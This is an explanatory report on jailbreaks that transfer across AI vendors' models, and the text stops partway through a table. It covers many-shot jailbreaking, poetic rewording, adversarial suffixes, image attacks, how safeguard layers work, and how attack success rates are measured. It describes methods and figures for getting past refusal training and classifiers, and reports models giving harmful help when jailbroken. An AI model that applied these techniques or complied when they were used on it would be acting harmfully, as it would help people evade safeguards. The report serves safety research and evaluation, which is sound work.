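# Publicly disclosed jailbreaks that worked across many vendors' AI models

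## What it means for a jailbreak to work across vendors

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past an AI model's safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a vendor (the company that develops and offers the model) takes to stop harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon. Some jailbreaks work, with little or no change, on models from several competing vendors. The best known of these cross-vendor jailbreaks are Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024, Skeleton Key (Microsoft, June 2024) and Policy Puppetry (the security company HiddenLayer, April 2025).

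A vendor that learns of such a jailbreak can fix only its own model. The research non-profit FAR.AI tested four vendors' models in June and July 2026. The resulting paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), warns that people whom one model refuses to help could look for another that will.

### What happens to a harmful request

Vendors use several safeguards at once because none is reliable alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its own in some detail. A request to Claude meets them roughly in this order:

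1. A safety classifier, which is a separate and smaller AI system, checks the request. If the classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the model from answering.
2. The model writes its answer. Refusal training has its effect here. It is the part of the model's training, completed before release, that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
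3. Classifiers check the answer too, sometimes before the user receives it and sometimes after, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).
4. Account monitoring runs over a longer period. Software condenses a user's conversations into summaries, which can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. Anthropic can then warn the user or close the account.

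Other vendors describe similar arrangements. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI, the maker of Grok, lists safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on requests and answers. It mentions the filters only for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Developers increasingly combine such layers, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review.

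A jailbreak is part of the text that the user sends. It usually targets the model's refusal training, using wording that gets the model to comply with a request it would decline if asked plainly. If the vendor also runs classifiers, the text has to pass the check on requests, and the model's answer has to pass the check on answers. Account monitoring probably comes too late to stop a jailbreak that works on the first try, but it is more useful against people who need many tries.

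The classifier can greatly reduce a jailbreak's success rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one set of attacks succeeded 74% of the time against a model with no added safeguard and 3% of the time when a guard model (another name for a safety classifier) was placed in front of it. Five of the six other safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of 74%. This is one experiment with one kind of attack, and users can trick classifiers too. But it suggests that a jailbreak that beats the refusal training of several vendors' models may still fail on those vendors' products.

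### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In this report, prompt injection means hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an uploaded document or the output of a tool. The user is usually the victim, as when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a document in which a stranger has planted an instruction. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user writes the prompt and wants the forbidden answer.

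Terminology varies. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, a document from the industry consortium MLCommons, treat jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection in which a user tries to evade a safety policy. They call prompt injection through hidden instructions "indirect" and leave it out of their benchmark. Whatever the terms, the two attacks differ in practice, because refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that are harmful in themselves, whereas a planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, like sending a file, that happens to hurt the user.

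### Two meanings of "universal"

Reports about cross-vendor jailbreaks often use the word "universal", which has two meanings. Researchers mostly mean that one jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) defines a universal attack as one that works on arbitrary inputs, and uses "transfer" for an attack that carries over to other models. A headline about a "universal" jailbreak may instead mean that it works on every company's chatbot. This report uses the word only in the researchers' sense. The opposite is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single specific behaviour.

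Even in the researchers' sense of "universal", someone has to decide how many requests a jailbreak must work on. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal on a model if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks), so one that works only on cyberattack requests can qualify.

Their results show that a jailbreak can be universal on one vendor's model but not on another's. An experienced tester assembled 500 jailbreaks without tuning them to any particular model. Of these, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were universal on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 385 and 231 add up to 616, at least 116 of the 500 must have been universal on both Grok and Gemini. At least 154 (385 minus 231) were universal on Grok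 alone.

The clearest example of the narrow kind is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, work that its classifiers should have blocked.

| | One vendor's model | Several vendors' models |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | At least 154 of 500 jailbreaks: universal on Grok 4.5 and on none of the other three models (Timm and colleagues) | At least 116 of the same 500: universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Timm and colleagues) |
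| **Narrow** | The Amazon researchers' method for getting Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities (Anthropic) | No clear case |

The figures in the top row are minimums, and they depend on the 75% threshold. A jailbreak that met the threshold on Grok but succeeded on 70% of requests on Gemini would count as working only on Grok. A jailbreak in the top right cell might also have qualified through cyberattack requests on one model and chemical weapons requests on the other.

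The Amazon case comes close to filling the empty cell. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, both from other vendors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It does not report that either model needed a jailbreak to do so, so this is evidence of what those models will do without one. The cell may be empty largely because someone who has unlocked one behaviour in one product has little reason to try the same thing on its rivals.

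### How to read an attack success rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when someone uses the jailbreak. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak five times on each of 50 harmful requests, which yields 250 answers. A judge, more often another AI model than a person, marks 30 of the answers as real help with the harmful request, and those 30 answers belong to 20 different requests. The jailbreak worked on 12% of the tries, but the attack success rate is normally counted by request, which gives 20 out of 50, or 40%. With only one try per request, the expected rate would have been about 12%.

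In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft Research, call the name "attack success rate" misleading because the number is a share of goals, not of attacks. They argue that many published comparisons between models or between jailbreaks do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

Some requests in "harmful" test sets are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at an earlier evaluation with 160 requests, in which models answered between 31% and 52% with no jailbreak at all. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two no violation. On a test set like this, a jailbreak that has no effect can still get a respectable score. Timm and colleagues chose their 360 requests more carefully. For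 half of them, two outside experts checked whether a harmless rewording would leave the substance of each request intact.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight known jailbreaks on three small models with 50 requests each, and scored the answers in three ways. The crudest judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which gave a translation-based jailbreak 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). An AI judge that looked at whether the answer was specific and convincing found 4 (2.7%). The researchers found the reason when they read one model's 50 final answers, 31 of which only translated the request back into English.

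Strictness does not explain all of the disagreement. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the translation jailbreak at 62.7%, far higher than the AI judge did. For another of the eight jailbreaks, it found no successes, while the AI judge found 56.

Judge errors are a particular problem for cross-vendor claims because they can differ from one vendor's model to the next. If a jailbreak truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the rate that a judge will report on average is

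$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. Their numbers imply a judge that catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. The example is hypothetical, but the problem has occurred. They cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful help and rarely made that mistake with other models.

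An AI judge may also refuse to grade a harmful answer. In the layered-safeguards experiment, counting those refusals as safe outcomes would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 hand-labelled attempts. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates held throughout the test, a jailbreak would need to succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%, so the counts of 385 and 231 are more likely too low than too high.

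A jailbreak's measured success rate can rise with the number of attempts. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, this is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. In a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one.

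Repeating a harmful request can work without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and none succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, the success rate was 50% by the AI judge's standard, 100% by the refusal-phrase standard, and about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. A jailbreak that gets 100 tries therefore has to beat 100 plain tries before its success can be credited to its wording. The number and arrangement of tries can also reverse a ranking. On another small model, one jailbreak led a second by 64% to 32%, but trailed it by 16% to 66% when each was limited to five answers per request.

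Testers also tend to report results for only one version of a jailbreak. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the success rate of the best single version with the share of requests that at least one tested version could unlock. The second figure was 18 to 33 percentage points higher. The tests on Llama 2 and its contemporaries used small models, and their percentages are not a reliable guide to current commercial products. But repeated tries raise the chance of success against any model that sometimes fails to refuse.

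**The route to the model.** Testers usually reach a model through the programming interface (API) that software developers use, while most users reach it through a consumer app. Vendors usually keep some safeguards on their APIs, so only a model that people can download and run themselves has none around it. But the safeguards on an API can differ from those in an app. Under Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, API customers choose whether to turn on additional safety filters and whether to pass along the user IDs that help the company trace violations to a person. Timm and colleagues ran all their tests through APIs, so their counts do not show what would happen in the Grok or Gemini apps. The size of the difference is unknown, but it could be large, given how much difference a single classifier made in the layered-safeguards experiment.

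### What "works on all major models" has to state

A claim that a model *can* be jailbroken needs only one convincing example, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that kind of finding from their criticism. "Works on all major models" claims more, because it compares vendors. Someone who wants to check it needs to know:

- which models the tester used, in which versions and when. Ten jailbreaks were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, which Timm and colleagues tested in the week of June 29, and none were on Grok 4.5 two weeks later;
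- whether the test went through an API or a consumer app, and which optional filters were on;
- whether every vendor's model received the same text, or the tester adapted it each time;
- what the test requests were, and how many of them each model answered without the jailbreak, given the same number of tries;
- how many tries each request got, what counted as a success, and how often the judge erred on each vendor's model;
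- the rate for each vendor separately. Averaged over the four newest models that Timm and colleagues tested, their 500 jailbreaks produced 154 universal ones per model, a figure that fits neither the two models with hundreds nor the two with none.

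## Why models from different companies fail in the same way

If one text gets past the refusal training of several companies' models, those models probably have something in common. Researchers have proposed five things it could be:

- every vendor trains its model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and these aims conflict;
- refusal training covers fewer languages, styles and formats than the general training that comes before it;
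- vendors train on overlapping collections of text;
- vendors use similar training recipes;
- some models learn partly from the outputs of other models.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from measuring how often a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer from model A to model B is the chance that a jailbreak works on B given that it works on A. For a fixed pool of jailbreaks,

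$$T(A \to B) = P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of the pool that works on A and $P(A \text{ and } B)$ is the share that works on both. The figure to compare it with is the base rate $P(B)$, the share of the whole pool that works on B. Suppose B is a weak model and 60% of the pool works on it. A transfer rate of 60% from A to B then shows no connection between the two, because knowing that a jailbreak works on A does not change the odds for B.

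In the results of Timm and colleagues, 385 jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5, and between 116 and 231 of them were also universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a transfer rate of 30% to 60%. The base rate on Gemini was 46%, which falls within that range, so the published counts don't show whether success on Grok made success on Gemini more or less likely.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested 28 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests that the two companies had used in their own safety testing. If a method counts as working when it unlocks at least 20% of the requests, 17 methods worked on GPT-4 and 7 on Claude. Of the 17 that worked on GPT-4, 7 (41%) also worked on Claude, compared with 25% of all 28 methods. All 7 that worked on Claude also worked on GPT-4, compared with 61% of all 28. Despite the gap between 41% and 100%,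 a method that worked on either model was about 1.6 times as likely as the average method to work on the other. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, and some of the 28 methods are combinations or weakened versions of others, so these figures are only a rough indication of what the two models had in common.

Most papers on jailbreak transfer take jailbreaks that worked on model A and compare how often model B answers harmful requests with and without them. This shows whether the jailbreaks affect B. To show that A and B share a weakness, a researcher also needs to know how well jailbreaks that failed on A work on B.

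### Following instructions against refusing

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection, a stage known as pretraining, and then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict, and that some jailbreaks work by making refusal go against what the rest of the model's training rewards. They call this "competing objectives".

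Researchers tested this idea by changing one part of a working jailbreak at a time. One jailbreak that relied on a set of instructions worked on 25% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude v1.3. Reversing the instructions cut both rates to zero. Changing the wording of another jailbreak, which had never worked on Claude, cut its success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%.

The conflict between obedience and safety would arise in any model whose developer wants both, which includes every commercial chatbot. Wei and colleagues trace it to the training objective. The published objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose approach GPT-4 built on, includes terms that penalise the model for drifting from its pretrained version, so even safety training trades some safety for other things. If that is right, a larger model with the same objective would have the same weakness.

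The evidence for this is indirect. Wei and colleagues had no access to the inner workings or training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they list this as a limitation. Their experiments show that a prompt's instructions matter, which their theory predicts, but other theories might predict it too. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood" and the account in *Jailbroken* as a hypothesis.

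The same prompt will not necessarily work on every model that shares this conflict. The most successful jailbreak that the researchers took from a public sharing site used role play, and it worked on 75% of the requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request presented in this way. This blocked one kind of jailbreak but left the underlying problem in place. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods worked on Claude, and at least one worked on GPT-4.

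### Gaps in what refusal training covers

The other half of the theory in *Jailbroken* is that refusal training covers less than pretraining does. Pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text, so a model learns to understand many languages, styles and formats in which its developer never taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

The paper's clearest evidence comes from harmful requests written in an unusual text format. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand the format, and 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read it, and they answered 34% and 38% of the requests. Only the models that could read the format were vulnerable to it. This could explain why rival models become vulnerable at about the same time, since their developers are all adding the same abilities. Many-shot jailbreaking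 also depends on an ability that vendors want, learning from examples, and it succeeds more often as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

In a much larger test from November 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. Most of the researchers work at Icaro Lab. The regulatory news service MLex describes the lab as a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, an AI safety evaluation company. DEXAI therefore has a business interest in the subject.

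The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and sent each one once to each of 25 models. The average attack success rate was 62%. Rates ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15 models were at 70% or more. The researchers did not report results for plain-prose versions of the same 20 requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

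In the second experiment, an AI model turned 1,200 harmful requests from a standard MLCommons benchmark into verse, and all 25 models received both versions. The average success rate was 8% for the original requests and 43% for the verse.

| Company | Models tested | Plain requests | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 3 | 9% | 66% |
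| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2 | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 2 | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 2 | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2% | 5% |

Every company's models answered harmful requests more often when the requests were written in verse, by a factor of between 2.5 (Anthropic) and 10 (Alibaba). This is good evidence of a weakness shared across vendors. But the rates still differed widely between companies. OpenAI's models answered about as many harmful requests in verse as DeepSeek's did in plain prose. The rate rose for 24 of the 25 models and fell for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.3% to 0.6%. Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's vendor predicted its vulnerability better than its size did.

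They also observed that small models often refused more than larger ones from the same company, and suggested that the small models could not work out what the poems were asking for. That would fit the earlier finding about GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pattern has exceptions, such as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which complied with 65% of the handwritten poems, while the larger gpt-oss-120b complied with 50%.

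The study's exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and because all three were among the 25 models tested, they graded some of their own answers. They counted an answer as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no useful detail. The researchers checked these judgments against human labels on 600 answers and report strong agreement. They acknowledge that AI judges tend to overstate harm but still call their rates a probable lower bound, which seems too confident to me given the broad definition of unsafe. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the verse versions of the 1,200 requests, and DeepSeek's models then showed the largest increase in unsafe answers, though the study cannot show whether that is a coincidence.

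The Indian Express gives the number of systems in the study as 31, but the paper lists 25 by name. The paper's text puts the Claude models at 45–55% on the handwritten poems, while its results table gives 45%, 35% and 10%. According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, the researchers alerted all the companies before publishing, and Bisconti said only Anthropic replied.

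Poor coverage of unusual styles is the obvious explanation for these results, but the study does not test it directly. The researchers told the German broadcaster DW that it remains unclear why verse works. Follow-up work suggests that poetry is not special. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports that folktales worked slightly better than verse. Its own experiments attribute the harmful answers to a build-up of stylistic oddities and word substitutions, not to any single poetic device. If so, a vendor that trained its model to refuse harmful poems would still have to deal with harmful requests in other styles.

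### Attacks found on open models

The best-known early claim that jailbreaks transfer across vendors involved computer-generated attacks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) describes an automated search for strings of text that would make models comply with many different harmful requests. The researchers ran the search on open models, which anyone can download and run, then tried the strings with 388 harmful requests on five commercial models not used in the search. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

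| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| String found on Vicuna models (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| String found on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row has the most striking figures, but it allows four tries per request, while the rows above it allow one. PaLM 2 also got more tries than the other models, because the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Even so, a single string raised the success rate from 0% to 37.6% on Claude 1 (specifically Claude Instant 1) and from 1.8% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5. The researchers selected the strings that did best on the open models, so the table doesn't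 show success rates for strings that did badly there.

Zou and colleagues suggested that strings found on Vicuna may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the strings also worked on PaLM 2. For models with no known link to Vicuna, the researchers suggested that some transfer may be expected among language models trained on similar sources, but they did not test this.

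Later attempts to reproduce the result were much less successful. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports extensive tests with the same search method. The strings often carried over to open models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, but not to models such as Llama 2 and Gemma, whose developers had used preference optimization. In this kind of training, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not even work on the 13-billion version. Transfer to GPT-4 was slight. The paper concludes that its results refute earlier claims of reliable transfer, but it does not claim that no strings transfer.

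A more recent study, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), used the same kind of string for prompt injection. The researchers searched for strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and kept 20 cases in which the attack worked. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate was 25% for strings tuned to one task and 36% for strings tuned to several. Success rates were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the multi-task strings. Refusal training addresses prompt injection less directly than harmful requests, so these results are only a rough guide to jailbreaks.

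Attacks that use images have carried over even less. Many chatbots accept pictures as well as text, and a search procedure can alter a picture until it works as a jailbreak. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Every altered image worked on the model it was tuned to. None worked on other models, even when the two models shared a language or image-processing component. An image tuned to eight models at once worked on all eight and on no others.

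Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. Four models had the same components and starting point, but three had received additional training data. An image tuned to the model without the extra data raised the rate of harmful answers on the other three from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. There was no transfer between two models that had the same starting point but went through different training stages. The researchers did get strong transfer to a target model by tuning the image to eight very similar models. A later paper, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), claims that some images do carry over to other vendors' models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

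Machine-made attacks transfer poorly between models, while verse works to some degree on nearly all of them. My best guess is that an automated search exploits the peculiarities of the particular model it targets. The 2023 study offers some support for this. When Zou and colleagues ran their search for longer, the strings got better on the open models but, after a point, worse on the commercial ones. A person who writes a jailbreak by hand has no access to those peculiarities and has to use something general, like a change of style. The poor transfer of machine-made attacks is therefore only weak evidence against the shared weaknesses that *Jailbroken* describes.

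### Similar internal representations

A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which researchers call its representation of the prompt. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a jailbreak that works on one may also work on the other. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

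To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others the model represented most similarly. Each model's results form a set of neighbour pairs, $G_A$ for model A and $G_B$ for model B. The similarity of the two models is the share of pairs that they have in common:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

They used only harmless prompts, so that the measure would not depend on how the models refuse.

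They then applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models (A, B), they tested how well a prompt's average score on A predicted whether it would work on B. Their measure is the chance that a prompt that works on B scored higher on A than one that fails on B, so 0.5 means that scores on A don't help predict success on B. Because it compares prompts on the same target, the measure doesn't rise just because B is easy to jailbreak, so it tests shared weakness better than a raw success rate does.

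Jailbreak transfer was never weak between very similar models. It was also strong between some dissimilar models, so similarity is not the only factor. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Because this finding was only a correlation, Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity between models to see whether transfer would change with it. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" on the "teacher" model's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. The student never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

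This experiment supports the explanation about learning from other models' outputs, and it is the best causal evidence for any of the five explanations. A model can come to share another's weaknesses by copying its ordinary, harmless answers. However, the largest teacher had 27 billion parameters, and the researchers measured transfer only from student to teacher. It is also unclear how far the result applies to the commercial vendors, which publish little about whether their models have learned from a competitor's outputs.

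Angell and colleagues go further and argue that jailbreaks succeed because of a flaw in how models represent text, not merely because refusal training has gaps. I don't think their results establish that. Two models with similar representations would probably also have similar gaps in their refusal training, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Other studies have looked for common patterns inside models. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that the internal representations of jailbreak prompts differ recognisably from those of harmless ones across several model families, including one with a different basic architecture. This difference does not explain why the jailbreaks succeed, since it appears regardless of how the model answers.

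Refusal itself may work in a similar way in different models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "refusal direction", an idea from earlier work, which is the average internal state of a model on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones:

$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(i)}_{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a^{(j)}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

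Here each $a$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for the last piece of a prompt. Angell and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that suppressing this one direction stopped several open models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. If commercial models also depend on a single direction, a jailbreak that weakens it in one model could weaken it in others. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the models' internals.

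### Overlapping data and similar recipes

Every large vendor trains on text from the internet, so their data must overlap somewhat. It is harder to establish whether this overlap causes shared weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides the closest evidence, comparing models that differed in known ways. A jailbreak that was reliable on one model carried over most often to models built from the same pretrained base model. A different data recipe lowered the carry-over rate by only a further 0.022.

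Pretraining therefore seems to matter a good deal. But two models with the same base model share their architecture and starting weights as well as their pretraining data, and the comparison does not separate these factors. Competing vendors normally have different base models, and the carry-over rate fell most when the base models differed. Of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 151 (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on all twelve models tested. Cross-vendor jailbreaks may come from a similarly small set of prompts, although these twelve models are not a sample of commercial products.

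Models from different vendors might share weaknesses even without overlapping training data. Angell and colleagues cite the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models trained on different data for different purposes gradually arrive at similar representations because they are modelling the same world. None of the studies discussed here varies the overlap in training data between two models while keeping everything else the same, so I would treat the role of shared data as conjecture.

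The case for similar training recipes is somewhat better. The Indian Express reports that all the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques, and the conflict described in *Jailbroken* would follow from that. But models trained with these techniques can still differ widely. In the 2024 replication, preference optimization made a large difference to whether machine-made strings worked on other models. In the poetry study, the success rate for verse ranged from 5% at Anthropic to 72% at DeepSeek, so whatever methods those two companies share do not determine how vulnerable their models are. Researchers know even less about whether a defence that works on one model also works on others. According to *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), nobody had systematically studied this.

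### Which causes have support

I would rank the five explanations as follows:

1. Gaps in the coverage of refusal training have the most support for jailbreaks that people write by hand. Tests on commercial models from many vendors agree with it, and so does the fact that a vendor can do much better than its competitors on a particular style. Nobody has confirmed it from the training data of a commercial model.
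2. Learning from other models' outputs has the best experimental support, but only on open models. Its importance for the large vendors is unknown.
3. The conflict between following instructions and refusing is plausible, and the experiments on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 fit it. They are three years old and indirect.
4. Similar training recipes probably contribute, mainly by producing that conflict and those gaps in every vendor's model. There is little evidence of a separate effect.
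5. Overlapping training data is conjecture.

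## Many-shot jailbreaking and the warning to rival labs

Anthropic disclosed many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024 in a research paper and a short post. The technique exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. If a prompt contains enough examples of an AI complying with harmful requests, the model tends to comply with the next one too.

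The attack would have been impractical a year earlier. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models at the start of 2023 could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, roughly a long essay. By April 2024 some accepted a million, the length of several novels. Researchers had already described versions of the attack with only a few examples, and ordinary safety training seems to have been enough to stop those. Longer prompts made room for hundreds of examples. They also make a model much more useful, so several competing vendors raised the limit over the same period, which exposed their models to the same attack.

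### Which models the researchers tested

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2.0. They used a model without refusal training to write about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. They checked 200 questions from each category by hand. The attack failed with five examples in the prompt and worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of a set of 2,000 answers.

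In another test, the researchers tried to make Claude 2.0 insult people who had asked it harmless questions. About eight examples were enough to get insults more than half the time, and 256 examples raised the rate above 90%. A separate group within the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers call this replication unofficial because their own team ran it. Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher success rate on Claude 2.0 than the other jailbreaks in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

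The evidence about other vendors is more limited, because the paper's main results on harmful requests come from Claude 2.0 alone. The cross-vendor test used only yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. It covered five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. With about 128 examples in the prompt, all five gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. This is good evidence that examples in a prompt can override the character that each of the four vendors trained into its models, but answering "yes" to such questions doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

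The paper did not test Google's models because they did not provide the probability readings that the researchers needed. The OECD's AI incident monitor still lists Google DeepMind's models among those affected, in an AI-written summary titled *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. Google's models may well have had the weakness, though untested.

The standard form of the attack also required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai, the two companies' consumer apps, did not support the kind of prompt it used.

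### The power law

Counting harmful answers reveals nothing until the model starts to give some. Anil and colleagues therefore also used a more sensitive measure. They took a fixed harmful answer to each request and calculated the probability $P$ that the model would give that answer after seeing $n$ examples. Averaged over many requests, the results followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

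The left-hand side can be read as the model's resistance. It is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely, and it falls to zero as that answer becomes certain. The right-hand side has three constants:

- $C$ sets how much resistance the model has at the start. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic and $K$ is zero, the formula gives a straight line, and $C$ sets its height. The researchers call this the intercept.
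- $\alpha$ sets how fast resistance falls as the prompt gets longer. It is the steepness of the line, or its slope.
- $K$ is the resistance that remains however many examples the prompt contains. If $K$ is zero, a long enough prompt can bring resistance as close to zero as the attacker likes.

The table below uses invented numbers. The model in the first column has $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, so its resistance after $n$ examples is $8/\sqrt{n}$. After 64 examples its resistance is 1, and the probability of the harmful answer is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The other two columns each show the same model after a hypothetical repair. One repair doubles the intercept and the other cuts the slope.

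| Examples in the prompt | Invented model | Intercept doubled ($C = 16$) | Slope cut ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
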